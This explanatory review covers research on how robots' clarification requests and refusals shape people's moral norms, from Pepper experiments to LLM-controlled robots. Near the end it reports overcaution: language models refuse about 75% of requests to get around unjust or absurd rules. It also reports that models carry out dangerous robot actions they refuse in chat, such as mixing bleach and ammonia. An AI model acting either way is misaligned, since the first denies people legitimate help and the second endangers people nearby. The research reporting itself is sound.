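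Jackson and Williams also proposed varying how much a robot can threaten or affirm face. A 2018 experiment by Ghazali and colleagues is only indirectly relevant. They varied a robot's head movements and tone of voice and found no significant effect on how much people felt the robot threatened their autonomy. Since the robot's words stayed the same, its capacity to threaten face may have barely changed.

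### The clarification experiments

Jackson and Williams's most direct evidence that talking robots influence moral norms comes from their experiments on clarification requests. The dialogue systems they examined ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning. If someone tells a robot to punch Sean and it knows two Seans, it asks which one. The question suggests that the robot would be willing to punch at least one of them, even if its moral reasoning would always stop it. Refusing to punch one Sean afterwards does not fully remove that suggestion.

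In their first experiments, participants read such conversations and imagined taking part. For the 2019 paper, Jackson and Williams used videos of a real robot, the 1.2-meter humanoid Pepper. They recruited 60 people online and excluded two who could not identify the robot afterwards, which left 29 in each of two groups.

All participants first read that robots should behave ethically and should not, for example, intentionally damage property. They then watched a short video in which a man asked Pepper whether a colleague's experiment was still running, and Pepper said that it had been running all night on one of two computers. This established that the computers mattered. Participants then answered two questions on a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible):

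- Would the robot believe it morally permissible to knock over one of the computers?
- Would it be morally permissible for the robot to do so?

In the second video, the control group saw the man ask Pepper to "inspect" the computer, while the other group saw him ask it to "knock over" the computer. In both versions, Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. Everyone then answered the two questions again.

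At the start, participants clearly thought that knocking over a computer was wrong, with an average rating probably between 1.8 and 2.6. After the second video, ratings of both the robot's supposed view and participants' own view rose more in the "knock over" group. Each difference between the groups was about one standard deviation, which researchers usually consider large. The estimates were imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95% intervals ran from about 0.45 to 1.61 standard deviations for the robot's supposed view and from 0.49 to 1.60 for participants' own.

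Jackson and Williams measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 331.1 times more likely if the groups differed on the first question than if they did not, and 309.6 times more likely for the second. Researchers often treat anything above 100 as decisive. When Jackson and Williams used the results of an earlier text-based experiment as their starting point, the Bayes factors rose to 1,773.8 and 2,103.5. The effect was about the same whether participants imagined talking to the robot or watched someone else do so. Bystanders may therefore be as open to the robot's influence as the person it addresses.

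The two videos almost certainly had different effects, but Pepper's question may not have been the cause. Only one group heard a man casually ask a robot to knock over a computer, and his request alone could have made the act seem more acceptable. That group also heard more about knocking over computers, and repeated exposure to the idea may have made it less shocking. Jackson and Williams acknowledged both possibilities. A third group that saw the request without Pepper's question would have helped to show whether the question itself had an effect.

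It is also unclear whether any moral norm weakened. Participants may have decided that the computers were unimportant while still believing it wrong to damage valuable equipment. Or they may have assumed that the robot's creator had a good reason for making it able to knock computers over. Jackson and Williams raised both possibilities, and the latter fits Clark and Fischer's claim that people look to the people behind a robot. Moreover, the second question asked what was permissible for the robot, so participants could have become more tolerant of a robot knocking over a computer without thinking it more acceptable for a person to do so.

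Both measures were survey answers given immediately after a ten-second video, so they cannot show whether the change would last or affect what anyone does. As Jackson and Williams pointed out in the workshop paper, they did not compare Pepper with a human who asked the same question, so the experiments do not show whether a robot has more or less influence than a person.

Jackson and Williams attributed the effect to people's perception of robots as social and moral agents, but the two questions did not measure that perception. Jackson and Williams also left open whether a voice assistant such as Siri would have the same effect. If the same question had that effect on a printed form, a machine could influence people's moral judgments without being seen as a member of their community.

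## What the theory implies for robot design and research

Jackson and Williams's main conclusion for designers is that a robot with social and linguistic skills also needs moral competence, by which they mean the ability to make moral decisions and communicate them properly. In their 2019 workshop paper, they argued for this mainly on the grounds that robots can change people's moral norms and should not do so by accident.

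Children usually get better at moral reasoning as they become more socially capable, so people are used to finding the two abilities together. In their 2021 article, Jackson and Williams pointed out that a robot could have excellent social skills and no capacity for moral reasoning. People who assume that a socially skilled robot can also reason morally may trust it too much when a moral mistake would have serious consequences.

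Jackson and Williams did not test this argument, and they left the question of whether people infer moral competence from social skill to future research. Their experiments tested narrower claims about what a robot's question implies and how people judge its refusals. Even if people do overtrust sociable robots, designers could respond in other ways, such as telling users what a robot cannot judge or keeping it out of high-stakes work. Jackson also later softened the claim. In the 2021 article, he and Williams wrote that social competence "would also necessitate" a corresponding degree of moral competence. In his 2022 dissertation, he wrote only that it "might create an obligation" to provide moral competence.

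### Repairing clarification requests

Pepper's question in the 2019 "knock over" experiment reflected a design in which robots ask about any ambiguity before they begin moral reasoning. Jackson and Williams (2020) changed that order in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*. They built the fix into DIARC, a robot control system that already supported both moral reasoning and clarification requests.

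Suppose a robot can see a red notebook and a green one, and has a rule against destroying objects. Someone tells it, "Destroy the notebook."

1. The software turns the speech into text, and the text into a logical formula in which the speaker wants the robot to destroy X.
2. It looks for objects that X could refer to and finds two equally likely notebooks. The old software would now have asked which one the speaker meant.
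3. The new software treats each notebook as a separate interpretation of the command. For each, it makes a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge of the world.
4. In each copy, it looks for actions that would achieve the goal. It checks whether they involve a forbidden action or result, and whether the robot could perform them.
5. It sorts the interpretations into acceptable and unacceptable ones and records the reason for each rejection.
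6. It chooses a reply according to how many acceptable interpretations remain. Here there are none, so the robot says that it cannot destroy either notebook because destroying is a forbidden action.

If several interpretations are acceptable, the robot asks only about those. If only one is acceptable, it assumes the speaker meant that one. For example, if someone tells the robot to get a vase and one of the two it can see is too fragile for it to handle, it says it will get the plastic one and starts. The robot could be wrong if the speaker meant a third vase that it cannot see. Jackson considered this risk tolerable because the robot has already checked that the action is permissible, and he suggested having it ask for confirmation when a mistake would be serious.

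The repair does not work for a command such as "Take the thing to the place", which might have thousands of interpretations. It also depends on the rules people have given the robot, since an action that nobody has forbidden will pass the check.

Jackson and Williams evaluated the repair with 80 online participants, after excluding one who failed an attention check. Each participant watched one of two videos. In both, Pepper tells a man he is alone in the office, and the man decides he deserves a bonus and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one, as the old software would. In the other, Pepper uses the new software's reply and says it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

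Participants who saw the new reply thought it less permissible for the robot to steal the box (Bayes factor 18.7). They also thought the robot would consider the theft less permissible (12,924.4), and they rated its reply as more appropriate (7,691.4) and the robot as more intelligent (797.6). The evidence was strong on all four measures, but much weaker for participants' own moral judgment than for their view of the robot.

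This experiment rules out two alternative explanations that the earlier one left open. Both groups heard the same request, so the request alone cannot explain the difference. Repeated exposure to the idea cannot explain it either, because the new reply mentions stealing more often than the old question does. Participants also had less reason to think the act was harmless, since the man called it stealing.

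But participants did not rate the act before watching the video, and, as in the earlier experiment, no group saw the request without a reply. So the old question may have weakened the norm against stealing, or the new reply may have strengthened it by saying that stealing was forbidden. The video of the old software also ended before the man could choose a box and Pepper could refuse. Jackson doubted that showing the refusal would have eliminated the difference, but did not test this. Participants were also not asked what they inferred about the people who built the robot.

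### Wording a refusal

A robot that recognizes an immoral command still has to decide how to word its refusal. Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that robots with moral reasoning will inevitably receive commands that could cause harm, and must be able to reject them. Safer robots may also refuse more often. In simulations reported in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot trained by trial and error had an unsafe rate of 0.5%, compared with about 25% for robots that followed simple refusal rules. But it refused 19.2 times per episode, compared with fewer than 11 for the others.

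A moral refusal threatens the requester's positive face because it expresses disapproval of what they want. Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Williams reasoned that a robot would seem harsh if it threatened face heavily over a minor violation, and might seem to condone a serious one if it refused too gently. They therefore proposed that a refusal should threaten face in proportion to how severely the command violates a norm.

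They tested this rule in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), which became a chapter of Jackson's dissertation. In their videos, Pepper teaches two students the board game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks Pepper either for a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper either mildly questions whether the student should be asking for this or rebukes the student: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" They recruited participants online and kept 58 after excluding two who failed an attention check. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply, in one of four balanced orders.

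Participants rated the harshness of the robot's replies from 0 to 100, with 50 as the ideal. They clearly considered the rebuke too harsh for the hint request. There was weak evidence that they found the question too mild in the wallet case, and equally weak evidence that they found the two matching replies about right. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the student for requesting a hint. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a robot should choose the milder reply when it is unsure.

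The other ratings fit the rule less well. Participants already thought Pepper too polite and too direct before it refused anything, so rebuking the request for a hint may have brought its politeness closer to the ideal. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the choice of reply made no meaningful difference to how permissible participants thought it was for the robot to obey. This is evidence against the hope that a sterner refusal strengthens a norm more, but it does not show that refusing has no effect, because every participant saw refusals. With only two requests and two replies, the experiment could show only that a worse request calls for a harsher reply, not that the harshness should be strictly proportional to the severity of the request.

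The concept of face does not produce the rule by itself. Face explains why a refusal has a social cost, but that cost alone would always favor the gentlest reply. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, made the missing part explicit in a simple model of a reply's overall value:

U = Σ(|Sa − Si| − |Sa − Sc|) − Σ(Ii × F)

Sa is the actual severity of the violation, Si is how severe observer i thinks it is, and Sc is the severity that the reply conveys. Ii is how much the offender cares about their image with that observer, and F is the reply's face threat. The first sum raises a reply's score for correcting people's views, and the second lowers it for the social harm.

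In an invented example, the requester is the only observer. A rebuke conveys a severity of 8 and has a social cost of 4, while a question conveys a severity of 3 and has a social cost of 1. Looking in the wallet has an actual severity of 8, but the requester thinks it is 3. The rebuke then scores (5 − 0) − 4 = 1, and the question scores (5 − 5) − 1 = −1. Giving a hint has an actual severity of 3, but the requester thinks it is 1. The question then scores (2 − 0) − 1 = 1, and the rebuke scores (2 − 5) − 4 = −7. In each case, the reply that matches the actual severity scores higher because the model rewards honesty about severity, not because that reply minimizes the threat to face.

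Wen and Williams regarded this model as naive. It adds the same amount for each observer, although being shamed before 112 people is hardly worse than before 102. It also leaves out victims, who may want to speak for themselves, and counts all face threat as bad, although a harsh reply may help an offender learn. They warned that robots that call out violations could become tools of surveillance or "norm policing". The rule still implies that a robot should sometimes be impolite, which Jackson discussed with a linguist and a psychologist in HRI Podcast's *The Case For Rude Robots* (2025).

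In a follow-up with 118 participants, Jackson, Williams and Nicole Smith varied the gender of the requester and of the robot's name and voice. Ratings of harshness again fit the rule, but the robot's likeability also depended on the genders of the robot, the requester and the participant. For example, men tended to like a male-presenting robot more after a rebuke and a female-presenting one less. Designers therefore cannot decide how a robot should refuse based on severity alone, though a robot that catered to such preferences might reinforce gender stereotypes.

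Later work from Williams's group also raised doubts about using a question as the mild reply. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) found in *What a Thing to Say!* that people expect robots to adjust their politeness, but not to copy human politeness exactly. People considered direct, formal wording more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal wording.

### Robots run by large language models

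DIARC handles language and moral reasoning in separate components, so Jackson and Williams could fix it by changing the order of the steps. In a robot run by a large language model, one model may interpret a command, decide whether to obey it and word the reply. Such a robot does not have to ask for clarification before it checks whether a command is morally acceptable, but there is no guarantee that it will make this check before acting.

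In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five dangerous tasks, including stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on the method of control. Six of the models also controlled a real robot. They refused in 18% of 612 trials when directing its grippers. Three of the six also controlled the robot by setting the angles of its joints, and refused in 41% of 252 trials.

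Poor perception explains some failures, such as two models describing the doll as a bag, but not all of them. When the researchers named the objects in the prompt, the models refused to put a lithium power bank in water in 68 of 70 text samples, but in none of the simulated trials with gripper control. In the real trials with gripper control, Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 attempts and still tried to pour in 18 of those 21.

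Jackson and Williams fixed the reverse problem, in which their robot seemed willing to do things it would later refuse. These models refuse in conversation and then do the same things with a robot's arms. The newer problem is more dangerous because a person who hears a careful refusal can reasonably expect careful behavior. Sun and colleagues did not measure what people expected of the robot, so their results show a gap in competence but do not show that people overtrust the robot. They also used only one wording for each task.

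The basic idea of the repair may still apply. Since the models refused far more often in text, designers could have a model judge each proposed action in words before the robot moves. Sun and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the model correctly recognized the objects. A list of forbidden actions like DIARC's would not solve the problem unless someone had thought to forbid putting pressurized cans on burners.

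The lessons about wording also carry over only in part. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the concept of face to analyze how 16 language models responded to 200 harmful requests in text. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, 90% were explicit, and none contained a hedge. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to 0–4%.

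The models adjusted their wording to the type of request, but not consistently to its severity. For instance, they did not use their most critical language for sexual and violent crimes, yet about 40% of their refusals on suicide and self-harm condemned the request. Jackson's rule needs some care here because self-harm is serious, but a person in distress doesn't deserve a harsh reply. A refusal should therefore reflect how much the requester is to blame, not just how much harm could result. Li and colleagues did not test how users reacted to the refusals.

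The ability to refuse commands also doesn't make a robot morally competent. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked language models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not hold, but this did not stop them from refusing. A robot that behaved this way could politely refuse requests it should have accepted.

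### Making robots seem less like agents

Designers could try to avoid the problem by making robots seem less like agents. People might expect less of a robot with a flat voice, no name and no small talk, and such a robot is much easier to build than one with sound moral judgment. The Roomba's low rating for moral agency in Ladak and colleagues' survey offers some support for this approach. A plainer robot might also discourage one-sided emotional attachment, a danger Jackson and Williams acknowledged.

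Jackson and Williams did not address this proposal directly, but their work suggests that a plain design may weaken people's tendency to treat robots socially without removing it, since they do this even with a Roomba. Making a robot less social could also backfire. Jackson and Williams suggested that people might be easier to persuade when a robot does not threaten their face, although they thought it equally possible that people would trust a more humanlike robot more.

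Designers can reasonably make a robot seem less capable, and this may reduce overtrust, but they would still have to decide what it should refuse and how. A robot that takes spoken commands has to respond to immoral ones however it looks or sounds. If it asks which cash box to steal, even in a flat voice, it implies that it is willing to steal one.

### Advice to researchers

Jackson and Williams recommended that any paper on social agency define the term and state its level of abstraction. For a robot run by a language model, that level could include whether participants know that the same model controls its speech and its movements. If researchers mean only that a robot behaves socially, they should call it a "social actor", or explain that they are using "social agent" informally.

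They also called for validated measures of social and moral agency. Jackson suggested estimating perceived moral competence by asking how likely a robot would be to do something immoral without knowing it. For social agency, Jackson proposed asking participants how far a robot can affect their own face, but noted that this would test only the theory's definition, so researchers should also ask what participants understand by social agency.

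Studies of robots should include a human for comparison, which Jackson and Williams's own experiments on clarification and refusal lacked. They warned in 2019 that the best thing for a person to say might not be the best for a robot. This warning fits Mott and colleagues' finding that people do not expect robots to copy human politeness.
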